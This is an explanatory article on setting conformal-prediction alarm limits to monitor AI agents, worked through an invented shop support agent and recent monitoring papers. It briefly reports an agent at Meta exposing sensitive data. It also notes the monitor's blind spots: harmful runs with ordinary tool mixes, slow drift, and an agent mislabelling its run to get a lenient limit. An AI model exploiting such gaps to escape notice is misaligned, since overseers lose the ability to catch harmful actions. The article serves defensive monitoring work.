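# Conformal prediction intervals for monitoring the behaviour of AI agents

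## What is monitored and what a prediction interval promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past observations to calculate a range that will contain the next one with a probability the user chooses. Computer scientists at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed it in the late 1990s to put error margins around the output of machine learning models. Operators can also use it to monitor AI agents. They summarise each piece of an agent's work as a number, collect these numbers while the agent works normally, and use them to set a limit that further normal values will seldom cross. A value that crosses the limit gives them a reason to examine that piece of work.

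An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions to complete a task. The actions may be movements of a robot arm or tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a database or payment system. A run (or trajectory) is the agent's work on one task, from start to final action. A behavioural score is a number computed from all or part of a run to summarise how the agent behaved.

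### A support agent and its score

In an invented example, an online shop has a customer-support agent with four tools, which let it search the help pages, look up an order, issue a refund, or hand the customer over to a human. Staff checked a few hundred early runs by hand and found that half of all tool calls were searches, 30% were order look-ups, 10% were refunds and 10% were handovers. These four shares are the shop's reference profile. The shop scores each new run by how far that run's shares are from the profile.

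For the distance it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Write $p_i$ for the share of tool $i$ in the profile, $q_i$ for its share in the run, and $m_i$ for the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when the run matches the profile exactly and 1 when the two have no tool in common. Here are two runs of ten calls each:

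| | Reference profile | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Look up an order | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Issue a refund | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Hand over to a human | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Score | | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Run B is plainly unusual, but the shop still needs a limit above which a score counts as unusual. To set one, it uses a calibration set of 99 later runs that were not used to build the profile. Their scores average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the 90th smallest is 0.20. The shop takes 0.20 as its limit, so the prediction interval for the next score runs from 0 to 0.20. Run A's score falls inside this interval and Run B's falls outside it.

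### The next value and the average

A prediction interval gives a range for the next single observation, whereas a confidence interval gives a range for an unknown fixed quantity, usually an average. People often confuse the two, which causes serious problems in monitoring.

Suppose the shop's scores follow a normal distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the average score is 0.108 to 0.132, while the 95% prediction interval for the next score is roughly 0 to 0.24. With 10,000 past runs instead of 99, the shop would know the average almost exactly, and the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.119 to 0.121. The prediction interval would hardly change, because individual runs would still vary as much as before. If the shop used the first confidence interval as its alarm limits, about 84% of ordinary runs would fall outside them.

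### Why three standard deviations is not enough

The classical alarm limit is the mean plus three standard deviations, which is 0.30 for the shop. The number of false alarms it causes depends on the shape of the distribution, which the formula does not take into account.

The chance that a score exceeds a limit set three standard deviations above its mean depends on the score's distribution. For a normally distributed score, it is 0.135%. An exponentially distributed score peaks at zero and has a long right tail. Its mean equals its standard deviation, so the limit is four times the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. With 10,000 runs a month, the normal score would produce about 14 false alarms and the exponential score about 183. A uniformly distributed score never reaches the limit. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance,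 allows a rate as high as 10%.

The shop has little reason to assume that its scores follow a normal distribution, since they cannot go below zero and a few runs will always score far above the rest. Those high scores also inflate the standard deviation, which raises the limit and makes the next high score harder to catch. Conformal prediction avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the past scores. For example, the 90th smallest of 99 scores stays at 0.20 whether the largest is 0.35 or 0.95.

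For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the approach distribution-free. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it holds for small calibration sets as well as large ones.

### Coverage and exchangeability

Coverage is the probability that a new value falls inside the interval, or the observed share of new values that do. The miscoverage level, written α, is the share of normal values that the user is willing to have fall outside the interval. The shop chose α = 0.10, so it wants coverage of at least 90%.

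That figure, called marginal coverage, is an average over all runs and over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected. It can hide large differences between types of run. If one run in five concerns a complaint, coverage of 60% on complaints and 97.5% on everything else still averages 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the intervals may cover too little in one subgroup and too much in another even when the overall guarantee holds.

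The one assumption that remains is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Suppose the shop writes 100 scores on cards, shuffles them and turns them over one at a time. This sequence is exchangeable because the shuffle makes every order equally likely. The draws are not independent, though, since a card that has appeared cannot appear again. Now suppose the shop reads the same 100 scores in date order, and that it gave the agent a fifth tool halfway through the month. The later scores will tend to be higher than the earlier ones, so the sequence is not exchangeable, and a limit calculated from the first half of the month comes with no guarantee for the second half.

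The main step of the proof is that if the 99 calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee limits only the share of normal runs that will raise an alarm. How many bad runs raise one depends on the choice of score. If the shop scored each run by the last two digits of the order number, it would still get 90% coverage, but the monitor would be useless for detecting bad runs.

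### Unusual runs and harmful runs

Even with a sensible score, an alarm means only that a run is unusual, not that it is harmful. The seven refunds in Run B may follow a product recall, in which case the agent did its job well. A customer with a one-line question may need only a single help-page search. That run is harmless, but it scores 0.31, well beyond the limit.

The opposite error is worse. If the agent refunds the wrong customer while using its tools in the usual proportions, the score stays low. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives a banking example in which one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are a way to split a payment to stay under a reporting threshold. No score computed separately for each transfer will detect this.

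Conformal alarms have a longer record in maritime surveillance, where researchers describe the link between unusual movement and danger or crime cautiously. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, write that unexpected stops or departures from standard routes "may indicate" smuggling, hijacking or a coming collision. Laxhammar's thesis, *Conformal anomaly detection*, starts from the observation that the large majority of trajectories are routine traffic and that the few dangerous or illegal ones may look unusual.

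*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict the steps of successful agent runs, then uses successful runs held out from training to set a conformal threshold on the model's prediction errors. In a failed run, the method labels every step whose error exceeds the threshold as a contributor to the failure. Knowing that the run failed makes this inference more plausible, but conformal prediction supports only part of it. At best, the guarantee limits how often the method flags steps from successful runs. Failed runs are not exchangeable with successful ones, so showing that a flagged step contributed to the failure requires separate evidence.

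### Where the method comes from

Angelopoulos and colleagues trace conformal prediction to rank tests and to the tolerance regions that Samuel Wilks described in the early 1940s. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) introduced the first version for machine learning, using support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on a small number of training examples, called support vectors. The method gives a new example each possible label in turn, refits the machine, and checks whether the new example has become a support vector. If only 10% of examples are support vectors, a new one has a 10% chance of being among them, so a label that makes it a support vector is suspect.

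Gammerman and colleagues tested their new classifier on 100 handwritten digits from US postal data, all of them a 2 or a 7. It made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used their own method to attach a confidence to each. Near the end of the paper, they remarked that their argument had used only exchangeability, not the stronger assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

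The drawback was speed, since every new example meant refitting the model from scratch. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) solved this in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* by splitting the data. They trained the model once on one part and measured its errors on the other, which they already called the calibration set. The size of those errors determines the width of every later interval. This is split, or inductive, conformal prediction, the form the shop uses.

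The paper tests the method on Boston house prices, with 99 calibration examples and 100 random splits of the data. Intervals with a nominal level of 90% contained the true price between 93.6% and 97.7% of the time, depending on the model and the error measure, so they were wider than necessary. Intervals with a nominal level of 99% contained it between 98.8% and 99.6% of the time. The lowest of these results is slightly below the target, although the paper reports that the success rate always reached it.

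Laxhammar and Falkman adapted the prediction interval to raise alarms about anomalies, first for ship trajectories in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). (The literature review in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits the method to Laxhammar's 2014 thesis.) Laxhammar and Falkman's detector ranks each new trajectory among the earlier ones by how strange it is and raises an alarm if the share of trajectories at least as strange is below a threshold. As long as normal trajectories are drawn independently from the same distribution, the false alarm rate stays close to that threshold over time. They add that a higher threshold catches more true anomalies but also raises more false alarms, and that a poor measure of strangeness can miss subtle but important anomalies.

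### Monitoring agents in 2026, and the trouble with "normal"

AI agents increasingly take actions that are hard to undo. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. It also reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent can stay within its permissions and still become unsafe as its behaviour changes. Their proposed monitor computes a divergence over tool calls, much as the shop does, but they leave its empirical evaluation to later work.

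Logging and storing every reasoning step quickly becomes impractical, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They point to an arrangement at the AI company Anthropic as a model. A light check runs on all traffic, and analysis that takes more computing runs only on the small part that looks risky, which cut the computing overhead of one safety filter from 23% to about 1%. A tool-use score could serve as the light check, since it needs only the names of the tools. People then review the alarms, and a larger α can give them more false ones to read. At 10,000 normal runs a month, the shop's staff would have up to about 1,000 false alarms to read with α = 0.10, and up to about 100 with α = 0.01. Security teams, which have used automated alerts for years, are already swamped by false positives.

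All of this requires normal runs to calibrate on. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, and that 87% of security teams claimed to have behavioural baselining mostly or comprehensively in operation. The company has a commercial interest in both numbers, and neither measures how well any baseline works. The numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the baselining question covered users and systems in general, and most existing tools were built around people.

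Somebody has to decide which past runs count as normal. Checking every run by hand would defeat the purpose of an automatic monitor, but adding all new runs to the reference data unchecked lets bad ones in. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that a human examine only the cases that raise an alarm, and that every new case join the reference data unless the human confirms that it is anomalous. The shop could manage this, but if the agent refunded the wrong customer with the usual mix of tools, the run would raise no alarm, so nobody would examine it and it would be added to the reference data as normal.

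## Theory: the coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction

Once the shop has decided which past runs count as normal, it can set a limit by sorting and counting their scores. A short proof shows that a new normal run will fall within this limit with probability at least 1−α. It is harder to work out what that probability averages over and how many past runs the shop needs.

### The algorithm

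For n calibration runs and a miscoverage level α, the steps are:

1. Fix the scoring rule, using only runs outside the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of every calibration run.
3. Compute the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the calibration scores and take the k-th smallest as the limit, written $\hat{q}$ and called the conformal quantile. If k is larger than n, set the limit to infinity.
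5. Score each new run and raise an alarm if its score is above $\hat{q}$.

To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose the shop had only 19 runs instead of 99, with these scores: 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.46.

| α | (n+1)(1−α) | Rank k | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 18 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 19 | 0.46 |
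| 0.01 | 19.8 | 20 | infinite |

A new run that scores 0.35 raises an alarm at α = 0.10 but not at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01, the limit would be the 20th calibration score, but there are only 19, so no run can raise an alarm.

If the shop has a forecast of each run's score, it can apply the same steps to the distance between the score and the forecast. With a forecast of 0.18 and a distance limit of 0.07, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.25, and a score below or above that interval raises an alarm.

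Step 1 is easy to break by accident. Suppose the shop tries two forecasting models on the calibration runs and keeps the one with the smaller errors. The scoring rule now depends on the calibration runs but not on the new run, so their scores are no longer comparable. The guarantee fails even though the runs themselves are exchangeable, a case that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise.

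### Why the guarantee holds

Assume that the n calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable. The scoring rule treats every run the same way, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

When all n+1 scores are sorted together, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, because swapping the new run with any calibration run leaves the probabilities unchanged. The chance that the new score is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).

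The shop has to set its limit before the new score arrives, using the n calibration scores alone. This makes no difference to the result. If the new score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, at most k−1 calibration scores are below it, so its rank among all n+1 is at most k. If it is above the k-th smallest calibration score, at least k scores are below it, so its rank is at least k+1. Falling within the limit is thus the same event as being among the k smallest of all n+1 scores, and

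$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. If k = n+1, the limit is infinite and coverage is 100%.

Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so coverage is less than 1−α+1/(n+1). With 19 calibration runs and α = 0.10, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With α = 0.08, the shop would need rank 18.4, which rounds up to 19, so coverage would be 95% instead of the 92% it asked for. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the same exact value, k/(n+1), where k is the rounded rank, for every case with a finite limit.

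Tied scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term to the upper bound for the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Agents that make few tool calls produce many ties. At the shop, every run that consists of one help-page search scores 0.31. If the limit is also 0.31, none of these runs will raise an alarm, and coverage may be well above 90%.

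The proof also shows why the rank uses n+1 and not n. Suppose the shop had 20 calibration runs and wanted 95% coverage. The new score is equally likely to have any of 21 ranks, so a limit at the 20th smallest calibration score covers it with probability 20/21, or 95.2%. Using n would put the limit at the 19th smallest score, since 19 is 95% of 20, and coverage would be only 19/21, or 90.5%.

### Conformal p-values

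Instead of comparing each score with a limit, the shop can report how extreme the score is. The conformal p-value of a new run is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

where the second term in the numerator counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one. With the 19 scores above, some new runs would get these values:

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
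|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is equivalent to raising one when the score is above the limit. If p ≤ α, at most α(n+1) − 1 calibration scores equal or exceed the new score, so at least (n+1)(1−α) are strictly lower. This count is a whole number, so it is at least k. The k-th smallest calibration score, which is the limit, is therefore below the new score. Every step also works in reverse. The run at 0.35 has p = 0.10, so it raises an alarm at α = 0.10 but not at α = 0.05, as before.

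A normal run therefore has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package built on this property. The package lets users attach a false-alarm rate to the output of an existing anomaly detector, whose raw scores usually don't correspond to one.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new run itself. Without it, a run that scored higher than all 19 calibration runs would have a p-value of zero and raise an alarm at every α, although a normal run scores that high 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that statisticians long left out the same term when they estimated p-values from random reshufflings of their data, which can push the false positive rate far above the nominal rate.

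The last two rows of the table have the same p-value, the smallest that 19 calibration runs allow, even though a score of 0.95 is much stranger than a score of 0.50. Staff deciding which alarm to read first should therefore look at the scores as well.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The limit is finite only if k is at most n, which requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Rearranging gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

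The smallest possible p-value, 1/(n+1), leads to the same condition, since no run can raise an alarm if this value is above α.

| α | Smallest calibration set | False alarms per 10,000 normal runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 10 |

An operator who wants alarms to be rare therefore needs a long record of normal behaviour. The shop handles 10,000 runs a month and can collect 999 in about three days, but an agent that completes 20 tasks a day would need seven weeks. If someone changes the agent's instructions or underlying model in that time, the early runs may no longer resemble the later ones.

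If the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, the limit becomes infinite without any visible error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that an infinite limit satisfies the coverage guarantee trivially. With 500 calibration runs and α = 0.001, the monitor would never raise an alarm, and staff might take the lack of alarms as good news. Using the highest calibration score as the limit would restore the alarms, but the false-alarm rate would be 1 in 501, about twice the rate the operator asked for.

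When the calibration set has the minimum size, the limit is its highest score, so a single bad run can determine the limit. In the 19-run example with α = 0.05, the limit is 0.46. If staff later found that the run scoring 0.46 had refunded the wrong customer and removed that run, only 18 runs would remain, and the limit would become infinite. The calibration set must be comfortably larger than the minimum for the limit to be insensitive to extreme scores, as it was in the earlier example with 99 runs.

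Hennhöfer and colleagues describe two ways to get smaller p-values from a small record. Cross-conformal methods divide the runs into several parts, fit the anomaly detector on all parts but one, and score the part left out. Each run then serves for both fitting and calibration, but the method loses the exact guarantee of the split method. The second way is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read p-values off it. These can be as small as the user likes, but they have no guarantee, because they depend on the shape of the curve where there are few or no data. Cross-conformal methods would help the shop little, because the shop's scoring rule needs only a reference profile, which is fitted on few runs.

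### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the shop will collect only one. Fang (2026) stresses in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that with a single calibration set, the share of new values outside the interval can be well above α. If the shop's calibration runs were by chance unusually uniform, it would set its limit too low and get too many false alarms until it recalibrated.

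If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the size of this effect has an exact formula. Let F(s) be the probability that a normal run scores at most s. The coverage that the shop actually gets is then $F(\hat{q})$. Applying F to each calibration score turns it into a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was, and it keeps the scores in the same order. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n such numbers, and this quantity follows a known distribution:

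$$F(\hat{q}) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

Its mean is k/(n+1), in agreement with the proof above, and its variance is $k(n+1-k)/[(n+1)^2(n+2)]$. At α = 0.10 this gives:

| Calibration runs | Rank used | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

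With 99 runs, the shop is close to the middle row. If it were unlucky and got 85% coverage, it would have about 1,500 false alarms a month instead of 1,000.

The variation matters more when α is small. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the limit is the highest of the 99 scores. The false-alarm rate averages 1%, but it has a 14% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. With this minimum calibration size, the guarantee holds on average, but an operator cannot closely predict the actual number of false alarms.

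A more cautious operator can ask for coverage of at least 90% with high probability over the choice of calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues achieve this by running the same algorithm at a smaller α, chosen using the Beta distribution. The shop would use the 94th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th, which reduces the chance that the true coverage is below 90% from 46% to 6%. The higher limit also lets more unusual runs through. With only 19 calibration runs, even using the highest score would leave a 14% chance of coverage below 90%.

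The shop can observe only the share of later runs that fall within the limit, which varies more than the true coverage. Over the next 100 normal runs, this share has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, because it reflects random variation in both the calibration set and the new runs. Observed coverage of 84% in those 100 runs would be weak evidence that the agent had changed.

All of these figures require independence, whereas the basic guarantee requires only exchangeability. The earlier example of 100 shuffled cards shows the difference. If the full pack is known, the first 99 cards determine the last one, so coverage given those 99 cards is either 0% or 100%. Coverage still averages 90% over many shuffles, so the basic guarantee holds, but the Beta distribution does not apply.

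### Coverage for a particular kind of run

The coverage guarantee also averages over different kinds of run, so coverage can still be poor for complaints even with a very large calibration set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why people want a stronger guarantee in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A patient told how far a drug will lower their blood pressure wants a range that is reliable for someone like them, not only for patients on average.

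Write X for everything known about a case in advance, such as a patient's age and symptoms or the wording of a customer's request. Marginal coverage averages over X. Conditional coverage at level 1−α requires

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every x, where Y is the value to predict and C(x) is the interval for a case with features x.

No useful method can achieve this for every distribution when X is continuous. Barber and colleagues credit Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) with proving that any method with this property must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Past data almost never include a case with exactly the same x. Without an assumption that similar cases behave similarly, the outcome at x could be anything, so only an unlimited interval is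 sure to contain it.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether it would help to require coverage of 1−α only within groups that make up at least a share δ of cases. A crude way to meet this weaker requirement is to run the ordinary method at level αδ. If at most a share αδ of all cases fall outside their intervals, those cases make up at most a share α of any group of size δ, even if they all belong to it. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones.

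Their main theorem shows that, when X has a continuous distribution, no method can do much better. Write $L_P(1-a)$ for the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage 1−a under a distribution P. Any method that meets the weaker requirement for all distributions has an expected length of at least

$$\inf_{c \in [0,1]} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

Setting c = 1 gives the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a version that uses even wider intervals but sometimes returns an empty one at random, which reduces the average length but has no practical benefit.

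The theorem rules out protecting every possible group at once, including groups that nobody would think to define. It does not rule out methods that protect a limited list of groups or that assume more about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method of the second kind by Zhang and Candès, which gives approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution. An agent operator usually has a short list of task types in mind, so protecting a limited list of groups is the more natural approach.

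### Calibrating by group

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the calibration set into groups, computes a conformal quantile for each, and uses it as the limit for new cases in that group (Paoletti, 2025, *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, lecture at Oxford). The original proof then applies within each group, because runs in the same group are exchangeable with one another if all the runs are.

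Suppose 20 of the shop's 99 calibration runs concern complaints. For α = 0.10, the complaint limit is the 19th smallest of those 20 scores, and the limit for all other runs is the 72nd smallest of the remaining 79. The complaint limit might be 0.30 and the other limit 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the single limit. Complaints would raise fewer false alarms, and the monitor would be stricter on other runs.

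Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because every group must meet the minimum size on its own. At α = 0.01 the shop needs 99 complaints, which takes about 500 runs if one run in five is a complaint. For a task type that makes up 2% of runs, it would need about 5,000 runs. Coverage also varies more in small groups. With 20 complaints, its standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points, about twice that for the full set of 99 runs.

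The shop also has to fix the groups before it looks at the calibration scores, and it must be able to assign a new run to a group without using the run's score. Letting the agent supply the label would be unwise, because an agent that wrongly filed a routine question as a complaint would get the more lenient limit.

Task types often overlap. A single request may be a complaint, involve an expensive order and come from a new customer. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a slightly raised limit for each group and applying the highest limit among the groups that the case belongs to. This works well when the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data, but the earlier impossibility result applies again when the collection is too complex. For example, an operator might describe each request by a list of numbers and ask for coverage within every sphere of similar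 requests that is large enough to matter. With 99 past runs and 199 or more numbers per request, the method could do no better than the crude solution.

### Missed runs and repeated alarms

These guarantees, whether marginal or by group, do not limit how many harmful runs the monitor will miss, and α is not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 monthly runs are harmful and the monitor catches 60% of them at α = 0.01. Staff would receive 30 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the alarms would be false even though the monitor was working as intended.

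Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling this share directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m runs, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m, and flags the j runs with the smallest p-values, where α is the target for the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. In their demonstration on a public dataset of space shuttle readings, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 20%, 18% of the flagged cases were false alarms and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies. This was a single demonstration of the software, and normal and anomalous agent runs may be much harder to tell apart. The procedure also needs very small p-values. To flag 30 runs out of 10,000 at the same target, the shop would need 30 p-values of 0.0006 or less, which are impossible with fewer than 1,666 calibration runs.

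False alarms also accumulate when the shop checks one run after another. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the limit is the highest calibration score. The next 100 normal runs all stay within it only if the highest of the 199 scores comes from a calibration run, which has a probability of 99/199. The chance of at least one false alarm in those 100 runs is therefore about 50%, although each run has only a 1% chance of causing one. A rule that declared the agent changed at the first alarm would soon be wrong. Detecting a change in behaviour from a sequence of scores requires a different kind of test.

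## Recorded agent runs: choosing the behavioural score

The coverage guarantee holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance, so it does not help the shop choose one. Researchers have proposed several kinds of score and tested most of them on recorded agent runs. Only some of the researchers used conformal prediction to set a limit.

### Scoring the run or the forecast error

Write $B_i$ for the behavioural score of run i. The shop uses this number directly as its nonconformity score:

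$$S_i = B_i, \qquad \text{alarm if } B_{n+1} > \hat{q}.$$

This one-sided limit suits a score for which only high values are worrying, such as the share of rules an agent has broken.

The alternative is to forecast the behavioural score from what the shop knows before the run starts, written $X_i$, and to use the size of the forecast error:

$$S_i = |B_i - f(X_i)|, \qquad \text{interval } f(X_{n+1}) \pm \hat{q}.$$

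Suppose the forecast is 0.08 for a question about an order and 0.18 for a complaint, and the calibrated distance is 0.07. The upper limits are then 0.15 for the order question and 0.25 for the complaint, compared with the shop's general limit of 0.20. An order question that scores 0.17 now raises an alarm, and a complaint that scores 0.23 no longer does.

These intervals all have the same width, even though complaints probably vary more than order questions. Dividing each error by its expected size, $\hat{\sigma}(X_i)$, corrects for this:

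$$S_i = \frac{|B_i - f(X_i)|}{\hat{\sigma}(X_i)}, \qquad \text{interval } f(X_{n+1}) \pm \hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}(X_{n+1}).$$

If the expected error is 0.02 for order questions and 0.05 for complaints, and the calibrated limit is 1.8, the intervals are 0.08 ± 0.036 and 0.18 ± 0.09. Coverage will usually be more even across the two types of run than with a fixed width, but only calibrating by group guarantees coverage for each type.

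Forecasts based on the agent's own recent scores can miss a slow rise. If the average score rises by 0.01 a week, from 0.12 to 0.30 over 18 weeks, a forecast equal to last week's average will be only about 0.01 too low each week. The forecast errors will look normal throughout, even though by the end most runs will exceed the fixed limit of 0.20.

### A valid limit can detect nothing

Scoring each run with a random number would give the shop exact coverage but a useless monitor, just as using the last two digits of the order number would. At α = 0.10, the monitor would flag 10% of normal runs and 10% of harmful ones, the same as inspecting one run in ten at random.

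Let F and G be the distribution functions of the score for normal and harmful runs, respectively. The false-alarm rate is $1-F(\hat{q})$ and the detection rate is $1-G(\hat{q})$. Calibration controls the false-alarm rate on average, but it uses no information about G. If harmful runs tend to score lower than normal ones, the monitor can do worse than random inspection.

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarise how well a score separates good runs from bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a score assigned at random and 1 for a score that ranks every bad run above every good one.

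### Why the score comes before calibration

Using the calibration runs to choose between scores breaks the guarantee, just as using them to choose between forecasting models does, and coverage can fall noticeably. Suppose the shop tries 20 useless scores, each a fresh random number for every run, and keeps the one with the lowest limit because a narrow interval looks precise. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.10, coverage will then average about 84% instead of 90%. The chosen score has the lowest limit only because its calibration values happened to be low, and new values will tend to be higher.

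Building the reference profile from the calibration runs causes a similar problem. The profile will fit those runs slightly better than it fits new ones, so the limit will be slightly too low.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep design and calibration separate by training a monitor to warn of failure while an agent is still working, then freezing it before calibration. They also build a simplified version that tracks each run through a small state diagram. Because this version's risk estimates come from the same runs used to set its limit, they call the limit an empirical operating point and claim no conformal guarantee for it.

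The shop can judge every candidate score by the same criteria. A score should rise when the agent's conduct worsens, but not merely because customers ask for different things. It takes less work to use if nobody has to label runs by hand, and it is easier to interpret if it does not depend on another model that might change.

### Distance from a reference profile

The shop's own score compares an agent's tool use with a fixed profile. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, combine a distance of this kind with a check on explicit rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. Their composite drift score at time t is

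$$D(t) = 0.6\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-\sigma_i(t))}{\sum_i w_i} + 0.4\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\text{obs}}(t)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i(t)$ is how fully the agent complies with rule i, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is that rule's weight. $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the distribution of the agent's recent actions, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution in a reference session in which the agent followed the rules. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are defaults that the operator can change.

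The rule term could catch errors that a tool-use profile misses, provided someone has thought of the relevant rule in advance. For example, if the agent refunds the wrong customer while using its usual mix of tools, the divergence stays low, but a rule requiring it to verify the customer's identity first may detect the mistake.

The divergence term still responds to harmless changes in the workload. Run B, with seven refunds after a product recall, has a divergence of 0.34. If it broke no rules, its composite score is 0.4 × 0.34, or 0.136. Run A has a divergence of only 0.06, but if it broke one of five equally weighted rules, its score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.06, or 0.144. The scores are nearly equal, so no limit can reliably separate the harmless run from the one that broke a rule. The shop would do better to raise an alarm whenever the agent breaks an important rule, whatever the composite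 score.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj compute the action distribution over a sliding window, so neighbouring values of D(t) share most of their actions. One unusual burst of activity can raise many values in a row, so the values are not exchangeable. To set a conformal limit, an operator could take a single value from each run, such as the highest.

The paper provides a candidate score but no conformal limit for it. Its listed contributions do not include a test of whether the score rises as agents begin to fail. Its main experiment examines how often both agents fail together in 18,000 two-agent missions.

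### Agreement between repeated runs

An operator can also run an agent several times on the same task and measure how often the results agree. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, defines the agreement score of a task x as

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_a N_a(x)}{k},$$

where k is the number of runs and $N_a(x)$ is the number of them that give answer a. The score is therefore the share of runs that give the most common answer. To use it as a nonconformity score, an operator would take 1 − s(x), which is larger when the runs disagree more.

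Mehta tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Each model answered each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82–87% on questions where the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where they followed four or more. The best measure of consistency for each model predicted whether its majority answer was wrong with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78.

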